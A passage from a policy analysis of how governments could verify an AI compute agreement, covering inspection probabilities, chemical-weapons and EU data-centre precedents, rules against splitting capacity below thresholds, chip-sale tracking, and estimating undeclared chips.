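where *S* is what it would save by violating for a year, *p* is the chance of an inspection, *F* is the fine, *u* is the chance that passing an inspection gets it off the list, and *W* is what being off the list is worth to it.

If a firm can save $1 million by violating, a 50% chance of a $1 million fine isn't enough to stop it. But if passing an inspection always gets the firm off the list, and being off the list is worth another $1.4 million, the expected loss from violating rises to $1.2 million and the firm complies. Regulators in Harrington's model can therefore get more compliance out of limited fines than the simple deterrence condition suggests.

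The idea works less well when inspections are as scarce as in the example. Suppose 20 of the 600 hosts are on the strict list and each gets a visit every year. That leaves 40 visits for the other 580 hosts. Their annual chance of a visit falls to 6.9%, and the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 9 to 13.5 times the gain. A host that cheated whenever it was on the ordinary list would go 14.5 years on average before a visit. If it then behaved for three years to get off the strict list, it would comply only about a sixth of the time.

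If one secret project can do lasting harm, partial compliance is worth much less than it is with pollution, where each tonne a factory doesn't emit is a benefit. A strict list would still be useful for careless hosts with poor records, but an agreement shouldn't depend on it to stop a deliberate violator.

### Random inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already combines tiers, declarations and random visits. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin, face the closest monitoring. Monitoring becomes lighter with each tier, down to a large group of ordinary plants that make no scheduled chemicals but have equipment that someone might convert to make them.

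This last group is the closest parallel to mid-sized AI hosts. The treaty requires a plant site to be declared only if it made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant that makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many chemical weapons contain these elements. The operator gives the site's location and main activities but states its production only as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. AI hosts worried about trade secrets might also accept reporting their customers' use in ranges, although inspectors would need exact chip counts.

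The treaty's inspectorate selects sites at random, with weights for fair geographical spread, what it knows about each site, and proposals from member states. It must give at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours. The inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration, and especially that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. Five days' notice may be reasonable for a chemical plant, where equipment is bulky and residues can linger, but an AI host could delete software and truck away several racks of servers in that time. A similar rule for AI would therefore make the permanent records even more important.

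The treaty also limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites in the two least sensitive groups, with a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites could receive five visits a year, or 12.5% of its sites. A country with 1,000 sites could receive only 20, or 2%, and a penalty would have to be 49 times the gain to deter a violator. The countries with the largest industries thus get the thinnest coverage, so this would be a bad rule to copy for AI. If one country had 300 of the 600 mid-sized hosts, it could receive no more than 18 visits a year, or 6% of its hosts.

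### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators may set inspection limits for reasons that have little to do with detection probabilities. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections of suspicious events. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States was asking for seven.

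The difference between three and seven inspections would have mattered, though probably less than the two sides made it seem. Suppose there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 4.3% chance of finding the test, and seven would have had a 10% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven visits would have left a lot of doubt. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley notes. Every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

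The 60 visits in the AI example would also be a political choice. At the rate assumed earlier, one team can make about 45 visits a year, so two teams could make all 60. Fourteen teams could visit every mid-sized host once a year. At 80% detection, the loss would then need to be only a quarter of the gain. An inspectorate of that size would cost very little compared with the chips it monitored, so money is not a good reason to stop at 10% of hosts a year. Governments would be more likely to object to what foreign inspectors might learn.

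Daley argues that this objection could become stronger as AI improves. Better analysis would help inspectors detect more violations, but it would also let them infer more of a country's secrets from the same records. Limiting inspectors' access would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand further inspections. For mid-sized hosts, it would help to agree in advance exactly which records inspectors may see and to keep visits short, even if that means more visits.

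### The EU's reporting scheme for data centres

The European Union has recently tried to collect declarations from companies much like those in the middle tier, though for a different purpose. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy and water use by 15 May each year, according to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*. If a site used all that power for AI chips, 500 kilowatts would support about 345 H100s, or newer chips worth about 600 H100e. The threshold is therefore close to the 500 H100e at which the invented middle tier begins.

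Initial reporting was poor. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35%. The share reporting varied widely between countries.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Data centres that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
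| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The 35% isn't a compliance rate, because some of the estimated 2,199 sites are too small to have to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. Nobody knows how many sites of that size exist. If all 2,199 were above the threshold, the compliance rate would be 28%, and it would be higher if many were smaller. The estimate of 2,199 is also shaky, since it relies partly on a commercial directory that data centres join voluntarily. No member state could tell the Commission exactly how many data centres it had.

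This is the most worrying result for a tiered AI regime, because the detection formula applies only to hosts on the inspectors' list, and a host that never declares itself has no chance of selection. If only 35% of the 600 mid-sized hosts declared, 60 visits would cover 29% of the 210 on the list, which would be the more cooperative companies, and none of the other 390. Governments should therefore build the list from chip sales before asking for declarations, and treat failure to declare as a violation in its own right.

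Much of the non-reporting seems to have had ordinary causes, such as late submissions and trouble uploading data for several sites at once. Many data centres also rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. The landlord may not know what those servers do, and its contracts may forbid it from sharing what it does know. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, has proposed that whoever operates the computing equipment should report its capacity directly, under an anonymous identifier. It suggests a threshold of 100 to 250 kilowatts. The proposal supports requiring declarations from the operator of the chips rather than the owner of the building.

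Worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting, in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Journalists, however, want more disclosure. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters requested the full data from all 27 member states, met what they call a wall of silence, and took the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention on access to environmental information. An AI agreement could give inspectors the individual declarations and publish only totals. Companies might then be more willing to declare, but outsiders would be less likely to notice a false figure.

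The EU's operators also had fairly little reason to lie, since the scheme began as a way to gather information. That may change, because the Commission proposed a common rating scheme in September 2026 and is preparing minimum performance standards, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Once a bad figure can lower a company's rating or breach a standard, operators will have a motive to report a better one. Hosts under an AI agreement would have that motive from the start.

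### False alarms

Even without that motive, many of the EU's figures were implausible. The Commission's consultants checked four measures, including a site's electricity use per square metre and how many hours a year it would have to run at full load to use the energy it reported. Some entries implied more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The consultants judged the figures from 76.8% of the participating data centres reliable overall. If AI declarations were equally poor, inspectors would have to query about 140 of the 600 hosts every year, more than twice as many as they planned to visit.

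Most such errors are probably innocent. The European Commission lists typing mistakes, faulty measurements and confusion over units. Some extreme values came from data centres that had been open for only a few months, so their cooling systems were running and their backup batteries were charging while they contained hardly any computers. An inspector looking only at the ratio of total energy to computing energy might have suspected hidden servers.

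On-site inspections would produce false alarms too, and violators may be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose an inspection has an 80% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest host. Inspectors making 60 visits a year would then raise about three false alarms. If only one of the 600 hosts is a violator, they would raise an average of 0.08 genuine alarms a year, so fewer than 3% of alarms would be genuine.

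| Violators among 600 hosts | Share of alarms that are genuine after one test | Share after a second independent test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 30% |
| Ten | 21% | 81% |

The second test in the table has the same error rates as the first. It helps only to the extent that it can fail for different reasons than the first. If a faulty clock has corrupted a host's log, checking the same log again will produce the same mismatch, but electricity bills or customers' invoices might resolve it.

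As with the largest providers, the two governments would need to agree on a procedure for resolving anomalies. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that inspections lose much of their deterrent effect if a violator can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every software bug as deliberate cheating. The draft calls for the host to disclose progressively more as an investigation continues, and for tests beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical.

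For a mid-sized host, such a procedure might look like this:

1. Inspectors send a written question and order the host to preserve its records. The host has ten days to answer or correct its declaration.
2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, a different team repeats the check with another kind of evidence.
3. If the mismatch remains, inspectors examine the whole site and the year's log, and interview staff and customers.
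4. A panel with members from both countries decides whether the cause was an error or a violation, and publishes its decision without the host's confidential data.

The first two steps should be routine and carry no stigma, or hosts will hide honest mistakes. A host that corrects an error promptly shouldn't face a penalty, though one that makes the same error every year might go on Harrington's strict list.

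Missing records need a tougher rule. The penalty for failing to produce a log that matches its hash should be close to the penalty for the violation the log might have revealed, unless the host can show that the loss was accidental. If the penalty for a violation were $50 million and the fine for losing a log were $100,000, a guilty host would always destroy the log and blame a disk failure. Honest hosts could protect themselves fairly cheaply by keeping a second copy of their logs elsewhere.

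## Deterring operators from splitting capacity to stay below a threshold

In the invented example, a host with 900 H100e has to file a declaration, and inspectors may visit it. If its owner moves half the chips to a new company, each company has 450 H100e. That is below the lower threshold of 500, so neither has to declare anything, although together they can still run 18,000 agents. A provider with 90,000 H100e would gain even more by splitting in half, because both halves would fall below 50,000 and face spot checks instead of full accounting.

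### Sites, companies, customers and periods

An operator can divide its capacity in several ways, and a rule against one of them may do nothing about the others.

| What the operator divides | Example | What inspectors would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One company keeps 400 H100e in each of 50 buildings | All the chips the company operates |
| Companies | Fifty affiliates operate 400 H100e each | The chips of all the affiliates |
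| Customers | A developer rents 400 H100e from each of 50 hosts | Everything the developer rents |
| Periods | A company operates 5,000 H100e for one month a year | Its highest capacity during the year |

In the first three examples, the total is 20,000 H100e, enough for 400,000 agents. In the last, the yearly average is only 417 H100e, so a threshold based on average capacity would miss the company. One based on peak capacity would catch it, but would also cover firms that needed a lot of chips for one weekend.

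Splitting slows a training run, whose parts have to exchange updates, much more than it slows inference. Independent inference sites lose some efficiency because they can't share spare capacity, and the operator pays for more leases and repairs. But even if splitting wasted a fifth of the capacity, an operator with 20,000 H100e could still run 320,000 agents. Closing ten of the fifty sites would not affect the other forty.

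Operators have legitimate reasons to spread chips across many sites, such as a shortage of electricity in one place or wanting to be near customers, so inspectors can't treat scattered chips as evidence of a violation.

### Adding the parts together

Under an aggregation rule based on common control, inspectors add up the chips of every company that the same owner can direct. US export controls already apply to subsidiaries based on their parent companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries, even if the company itself is elsewhere.

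The export rule only has to trace one company up to its parent. To add up capacity, inspectors would have to find everything the parent controls, including companies in which it has no majority stake. The monitoring rule should therefore also cover control by contract, such as a right to decide what runs on the chips.

A customer-based rule would add up the capacity one tenant rents from different hosts. It depends on hosts verifying their tenants' identities and on a low cut-off for reporting tenants. If hosts had to name only tenants with more than 500 H100e, a developer renting 400 H100e from each of 50 hosts would appear in no declaration. The smallest hosts declare nothing, so capacity rented from them would be missing whatever the cut-off.

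Inspectors could also group sites by workload, counting together those that do the same work for the same person. This could catch accomplices who have no common owner, but inspectors would need logs to apply it. Who assigns the tasks and who receives the results is a better test of a shared workload than which model the sites run, because matching by model would count thousands of unrelated firms running one popular open-weight model as a single provider. The better test would still cover a volunteer science project that sends calculations to thousands of home computers, so the agreement would need some exemptions.

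### The cluster definition in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to place every "covered chip cluster" under monitoring, and it defines a cluster through an aggregation rule with several parts.

| Wording | What it covers | Does it catch separate inference sites? |
|---|---|---|
| "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" | Loose chips as well as finished machines | Unclear, because the draft doesn't define a "set" |
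| Computing capacity or memory "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" | Anything above 15,824 trillion operations per second or 1,280 gigabytes | Only if each site is above the limit or another clause joins them |
| "physically co-located" | Chips in the same place | No |
| More than 25 gigabits per second between machines | Sites with fast links | Usually not |
| "networked to perform workloads together" | Joint work over any connection | Sometimes |

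The draft's examples of a "set" are all machines or groups of machines in one place, such as a rack of 72 GB200 chips or three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. This suggests that a set doesn't include all the chips one company owns anywhere, though the word could be read that broadly.

The limit of 16 H100e serves mainly to make prohibited training impractically slow, and the bandwidth limit is also aimed at training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft, set the bandwidth limit below the speed of links between AI servers but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Inference needs far less bandwidth. At the earlier estimate of 1,000 tokens per second for each H100e, and about 200 bytes per token with packaging, 16 H100e would send out roughly 26 megabits per second, about a thousandth of the limit.

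Inference sites are most likely to fall under the last clause. Fifty sites are arguably performing a workload together if one program distributes a stream of tasks among them, but probably not if each has its own copy of the model and serves its own users, even if one person owns them all.

The last clause already covered training spread over many small sites. But a rule may forbid something without being enforceable, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out. An operator could hold thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and deny wrongdoing if inspectors found one of the groups.

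MIRI added the memory limit in 2026 because the original definition counted only arithmetic speed, and some chips have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed. A site using those chips could stay within the original limit and still hold a larger part of a model in training. According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires the evader to use five times as many sites. These figures are less certain than measurements because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

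The memory limit constrains inference much less. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits into 1,280 gigabytes with 280 to spare, so an exempt site could run it on its own. An operator who had to spread the same chips over more sites would pay more rent but lose little output.

Scher and colleagues' definition suits their aim, which is to stop training while letting people go on using existing models. An agreement on inference would need a different definition that counts all chips under common control or direction, wherever they are and whether or not a network connects them.

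Other parts of the draft would carry over more easily. It bars governments from breaking up clusters to escape the definition and from housing chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. The treaty's technical body can order them to consolidate. Such an order would work equally well against training and inference because it limits the number of sites directly.

### "Significant" computing power in American law

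The US limits on remote access to chips, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and in force since 19 November 2026, include an aggregation rule that already applies to companies. BIS (2026) says the limits are meant to prevent anyone from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

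Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a chip supplier to have a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts below the threshold and later passes it.

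"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100 equivalents, enough to run about 15,000 agents. TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips.

The rule only partly aggregates capacity. It counts computing power at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud services balance work among their sites in this way, so the rule would probably treat those sites as one. It doesn't seem to combine sites that operate independently, so two unlinked data centres could each provide 700 H100e to the same Chinese company without either exceeding the threshold,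 even though the company would have 1,400.

It is also unclear whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to different customers. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100e at one site. Their combined 1,000 H100e would be above the threshold, but none would come close if counted separately.

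Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether the rule might aggregate them, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation can be legitimate, since a separate facility is easier to control, but it is also the response one would expect to a threshold with a narrow aggregation rule. The wording may still change, as the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm names the threshold and the aggregation method as issues for companies to raise.

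### Making splitting an offence

Operators may find an arrangement that even a carefully written aggregation rule doesn't cover, so governments could make it a separate offence to divide capacity in order to avoid a duty.

American law deals with split cash transactions in two ways. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must count several transactions as one if they know that the same person made them on the same day. Federal law also makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report, even if the money has no connection to another crime such as drug dealing or tax evasion.

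The same approach would be useful for inference, because inspectors often can't establish what a group of chips ran last month. If they found that one person had divided 20,000 H100e among fifty companies to avoid declaring them, they could act on that evidence alone.

The hard part is proving that an operator split its capacity to stay below the threshold. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to show that a defendant knew splitting cash transactions was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to avoid it.

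The offence also affected people who had done nothing else wrong. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses that had repeatedly deposited legally earned cash in amounts under $10,000. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that comes from an illegal source or that someone has split up to hide another crime. An AI agreement could similarly harm companies, which may have several small sites for ordinary reasons. Operators should be able to describe an arrangement to the inspectorate in advance and get a binding answer on whether its parts will be counted together. An operator that misunderstood the rule and promptly corrected its declaration should face a small penalty at most.

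A treaty binds governments, so each would have to make splitting capacity a crime under its own law and prosecute its own companies. If discovery is rare, as with spot checks, the penalty would have to be many times the gain to deter splitting.

### How Spanish firms reacted to a threshold

Tax authorities have more experience than AI regulators with companies that try to look small. In 1995 Spain set up a special unit to monitor companies with annual revenue above €6 million. Companies just above and just below that threshold face the same tax rates and fill in the same forms, but the special unit has more auditors per company, and they are on average better qualified, so the main benefit of staying below the threshold is less scrutiny.

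Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, used the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million to find out how many did so. Their method, called a bunching test, relies on the fact that there are normally fewer firms at each higher level of revenue, and that the number declines smoothly. It works as follows:

1. Sort the firms into narrow bands of revenue and count the firms in each band.
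2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around €6 million. The curve estimates how many firms would be in those bands if there were no threshold.
3. Compare the curve with the real counts. Firms that have reduced their reported revenue appear as an excess just below the threshold and a shortfall just above it.
4. Widen the gap in the curve until the excess and the shortfall are about equal, since every extra firm below the line should be missing from above it.

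The average reduction in reported revenue is then approximately

excess firms below the threshold / firms the curve predicts per euro of revenue.

Suppose the curve predicts one firm for every €1,000 of revenue. An excess of 94 firms would then mean an average reduction of €94,000 in reported revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found a reduction of this size, about 1.6% of revenue. The average includes firms that didn't react. Those that did reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less, or 4.6% to 8.7% of their revenue.

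Scrutiny seems to have mattered more to these firms than tax rates. Spain also taxed companies below a certain size at a corporate rate five percentage points lower than normal, but the same method showed no bunching at that limit.

Much of the firms' reaction to the €6 million threshold was probably false reporting. If they had only produced less, they would have spent less on both materials and wages, but their accounts don't fit that pattern. The excess of firms below the threshold is spread over a range instead of forming a single spike, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest that some owners may also have divided a firm into several legal entities. The Spanish tax agency has documented such cases, and a study of Japanese firms found something similar at the threshold for sales tax.

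Firms whose sales were easiest to trace reacted most. In industries such as metal manufacturing, which sell mostly to other businesses, the average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels it was only €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers keep records of what they buy, which auditors can compare with the seller's accounts, but few diners keep a receipt. So if no AI providers bunch below the upper threshold, full accounting may be too weak to worry them.

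AI inspectors would find the test harder to use. At the lower threshold, they would have declarations from providers just above it but nothing from those just below, unless they had sales records for both. At the upper threshold, there would be too few providers to fit a smooth curve, so it would make more sense to look for individual companies that stop growing at 49,000 H100e while the world's stock of chips triples.

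### Duties that rise with size

Firms bunch below a threshold because their duties jump when they cross it. Suppose a provider with capacity *X* pays *K*(*X*) a year to comply. If it splits into *n* equal parts, the total becomes

*n* × *K*(*X*/*n*).

If the cost of compliance is proportional to capacity, an operator that splits its capacity pays the same total. Splitting saves money only if the smaller parts have lighter duties per chip.

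Compliance costs could jump sharply at the upper threshold. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.6 billion, so a monitoring system costing 1% of that would add about $16 million. Governments could reduce the jump by adding duties in steps as capacity grows. Hosts with more than 5,000 H100e might keep a full log of their work, those with more than 20,000 might also meter the electricity going to their computing equipment, and only those above 50,000 would install network taps.

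At the lower threshold, the annual declaration would probably cost less than setting up and running a second company to avoid it. Most honest hosts would then have no reason to split, and inspectors could be more suspicious of those that still did. Duties that increase gradually with capacity would do little to deter a host that splits to hide a violation, because it has more at stake than the cost of paperwork.

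The chance of an inspection can also rise gradually with a host's size. The size-weighted draw in the middle tier gives a host with 14,000 H100e a 35% chance of a visit each year and a host with 2,000 a 5% chance, or 0.25 percentage points for every 100 H100e. If the same rate applied below the threshold, a site with 400 H100e would have a 1% chance and a site with 16 a 0.04% chance.

For a tail of 600,000 H100e, this would take about 15 visits a year, in addition to the 60 in the middle tier. A provider could no longer reduce its expected visits to zero by splitting up. The smallest operators would still have no duty to declare, and almost none would ever be inspected. However, to draw sites at random, inspectors would need a list of addresses from another source, such as the companies that sell the chips.

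### Finding one site in a hundred

Suppose an operator spreads 40,000 H100e over 100 sites of 400 each, and inspectors have a 1% chance of discovering any given site within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 sites escape is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The probability that inspectors discover at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63%.

With only 20 sites, the probability of discovery would be 18%. A rule that forces an evader to use five times as many sites, as MIRI expects the memory limit to do for training, can make discovery much more likely. This holds only if small sites are as easy to find as large ones. If a site's chance of being found is proportional to its size, as in the weighted draw, 2,500 sites of 16 H100e also give a probability of 63%.

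Finding one site may not achieve much. The operator loses at most 400 H100e, or 1% of its capacity, and may lose nothing, because a lone site of that size looks like it belongs to a small company that doesn't have to file a declaration. Inspectors have to connect the site to the others before they can show that anyone has avoided a duty.

If *p* is the chance of finding each site, and *r* is the chance that a discovered site leads inspectors to the rest, the probability of exposing the whole scheme in a year is

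1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that one site leads to the rest | Chance of exposing the scheme in a year (100 sites, *p* = 1%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% |

Inspectors are probably less likely to discover that sites share an operator when the sites run inference than when they train a model together. Training sites have to keep exchanging updates, and MIRI thinks that inspecting one of them may reveal the whole network, although an evader could make this difficult. Independent inference sites need much less contact with one another, so inspectors would have to rely more on ownership records, payments, purchases and staff.

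The chances of finding each site aren't independent either. If the operator bought the chips for all 100 sites from one dealer, the dealer's records could expose all of them. But if the operator knew how to satisfy an inspector at one site, the same approach might work at the other 99.

### Reports from chip sellers

Sellers know about purchases by operators that never file a declaration, and there are few large sellers. Scher and colleagues point to Nvidia's lead in chip design and to the two or three companies that dominate the supply of the fast memory AI chips need. If sellers reported their sales, most of the work would fall on a few large companies instead of tens of thousands of small ones.

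The draft treaty would monitor new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster. For small sales of loose chips, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every chip and every sale above 1 H100e but left it out, partly because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters. That argument doesn't work for a tiered regime on inference, which by design leaves the tail unaccounted for (600,000 H100e in the invented example).

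For instance, sellers could report the serial numbers, buyer, payment source and delivery address for each sale above 8 H100e. Inspectors could then look for seemingly unrelated buyers that share a payer or an address. If one investor had paid for 400 H100e at each of 50 companies, the pattern might be obvious in the combined records even though no single order looked unusual.

Exporters already collect some information of this kind. A US rule from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users who are in China, Russia and six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

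Sales records go out of date when owners resell their chips, so resales would need to be reported too. Chips sold before the agreement began would be harder to trace, particularly if they had been resold several times. The reports would also give governments a list of small operators that are otherwise not monitored. Sales records are less intrusive than inspections because they do not show how the chips are used, but some owners would still object.

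### Informants and challenge inspections

An informant may know how the sites are connected, which a random visit might never reveal. MIRI argues that a secret training network of the kind it modelled would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Nobody could guarantee that all of those technicians would keep it secret.

The argument is weaker for inference. An operator with 100 sites might need only a few dozen technicians. Most of them would know only a handful of sites and might think they were working for ordinary small hosts. If each person who understood the scheme had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 10% with ten such people and 63% with a hundred.

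Rewards could improve those odds. The 40,000 H100e in the example would cost about $1.25 billion at 2025 prices, so an informant paid 1% of the value of the confiscated chips would receive $12.5 million. The reward program should also pay for partial information, such as a technician's report that five supposedly unrelated companies use the same equipment and have the same manager. If a government was behind the split, its employees would need protection more than money, and Scher and colleagues suggest that states could offer whistleblowers asylum as well as payment.

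A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Under the draft treaty, challenge inspections need approval from an executive council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council makes proactive decisions by consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as one, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues made these inspections harder to stop by modelling them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because a request amounts to a public accusation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a less confrontational option called complementary access, which lets its inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material in states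 that have accepted it. A similar right to ask questions and make short visits would suit small AI sites, where most suspicions will have an innocent explanation.

Monitoring would also require enough inspectors to visit several sites at once, because a visit to one could alert staff at the others. If sales records connected twelve sites to the same payer, searching them all on the same day would take twelve teams. Two teams are enough for the 60 routine visits a year in the middle tier, so governments would have to keep other trained inspectors in reserve or borrow them from national agencies.

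## Estimating the tail and adding up everything left unverified

Governments that exempt small operators will still want to know how much computing power those operators have in total. If the tail held 3 million H100e instead of the 600,000 in the invented example, it could run 60 million agents, and the case for ignoring it would be much weaker. Inspectors can't count these chips directly without monitoring the exempt operators, so they have to rely on other evidence.

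### Subtracting declared chips from chips made

The simplest estimate starts with every chip ever made and removes those that somebody has explained:

undeclared capacity = capacity made − capacity retired − capacity declared.

In the invented example, manufacturers have made 20 million H100e and the top two tiers have declared 19.4 million. If no chips have been retired, the tail holds the remaining 0.6 million. But a 5% uncertainty in the production figure is 1 million H100e, so the tail could hold anything from zero to 1.6 million. To estimate the tail to within 100,000 H100e, governments would need a production figure accurate to 0.5%.

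Public estimates are much less precise than that. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Some of the errors should cancel out in a worldwide total, but probably not enough to get within 5%. Governments could do much better by requiring manufacturers to hand over their production records.

Those records wouldn't show how many chips have worn out. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts between three and six years. If the world's stock has tripled every year, about 3.7% of the capacity ever made is more than three years old, which is 740,000 H100e out of 20 million. If chips last three years, all of that older capacity has worn out, and if they last six, nearly all of it is still running. This uncertainty is larger than the invented tail. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify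 their destruction, so nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

Timing causes an even larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that companies were running only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e they had bought by the end of 2025. The difference of 4 million is nearly seven times the invented tail, and it can arise without any secret data centres. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the finished machines may then sit unused until a building or a power connection is ready. If installation took six months instead of the three that Epoch AI assumes, only 12 million H100e would have been running, and the gap would be 8 million.

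The delay also changes over time. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it was installing some chips within weeks. Inspectors should therefore ask for declarations of chips in storage, in transit and in use, all for the same date. Manufacturers would have to declare their own stock too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of the ownership totals.

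Suppliers of the fast memory used in AI chips can provide a partial check on production figures. Epoch AI compares the supply of this memory with the amount that known chips would use. In the last quarter of 2024, the share it could assign only to "Other" rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls. A similar jump could alert inspectors to undeclared chip production, although stockpiling would look the same at first.

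Even a perfect subtraction would give only a total, without showing who holds the compute. The missing 0.6 million H100e could belong to 15,000 small companies or to one secret military data centre. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Subtraction would count any undeclared part of that in the same total as university servers.

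### Following serial numbers through resale

Governments can avoid most of these errors by tracking individual chips. Factories record each chip's serial number, which should later appear in a provider's register, a declared warehouse's inventory, a certificate of destruction or the record of a sale too small to require a declaration. Inspectors would then have a list of the chips missing from all of these later records, with the last known buyer of each.

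A chip is most likely to become untraceable when its owner resells it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would require buyers of AI chips to register with the government and get permission before reselling them. A lighter rule would make the registered owner responsible for a chip until someone else registers it. Sellers would then have a reason to report the sale, much as people who sell a car want their name off its registration.

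Foreign inspectors wouldn't need to read every record. Scher and colleagues propose that they spot-check limited samples of sales data, which would also reveal less about a company's customers. The IAEA has a formula for the size of such samples:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*<sup>1/*D*</sup>),

where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of false ones that inspectors want to be able to catch, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. For 8 million chip records, of which 8,000 are false, a sample of about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Inspectors would still have to recognise it as false, for example by asking to see the chip.

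Public information about the chips sold has large gaps. Epoch AI can't say who owns roughly a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold, and it mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Checking serial numbers against an on-site count could confirm or refute such an allegation.

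Scher and colleagues expect governments to take about 100 days to register clusters above 100 H100e and two years to register those between 16 and 100. They don't expect anyone to register single chips. Governments would have to estimate much of the tail statistically for at least the first two years.

### Extrapolating from larger providers

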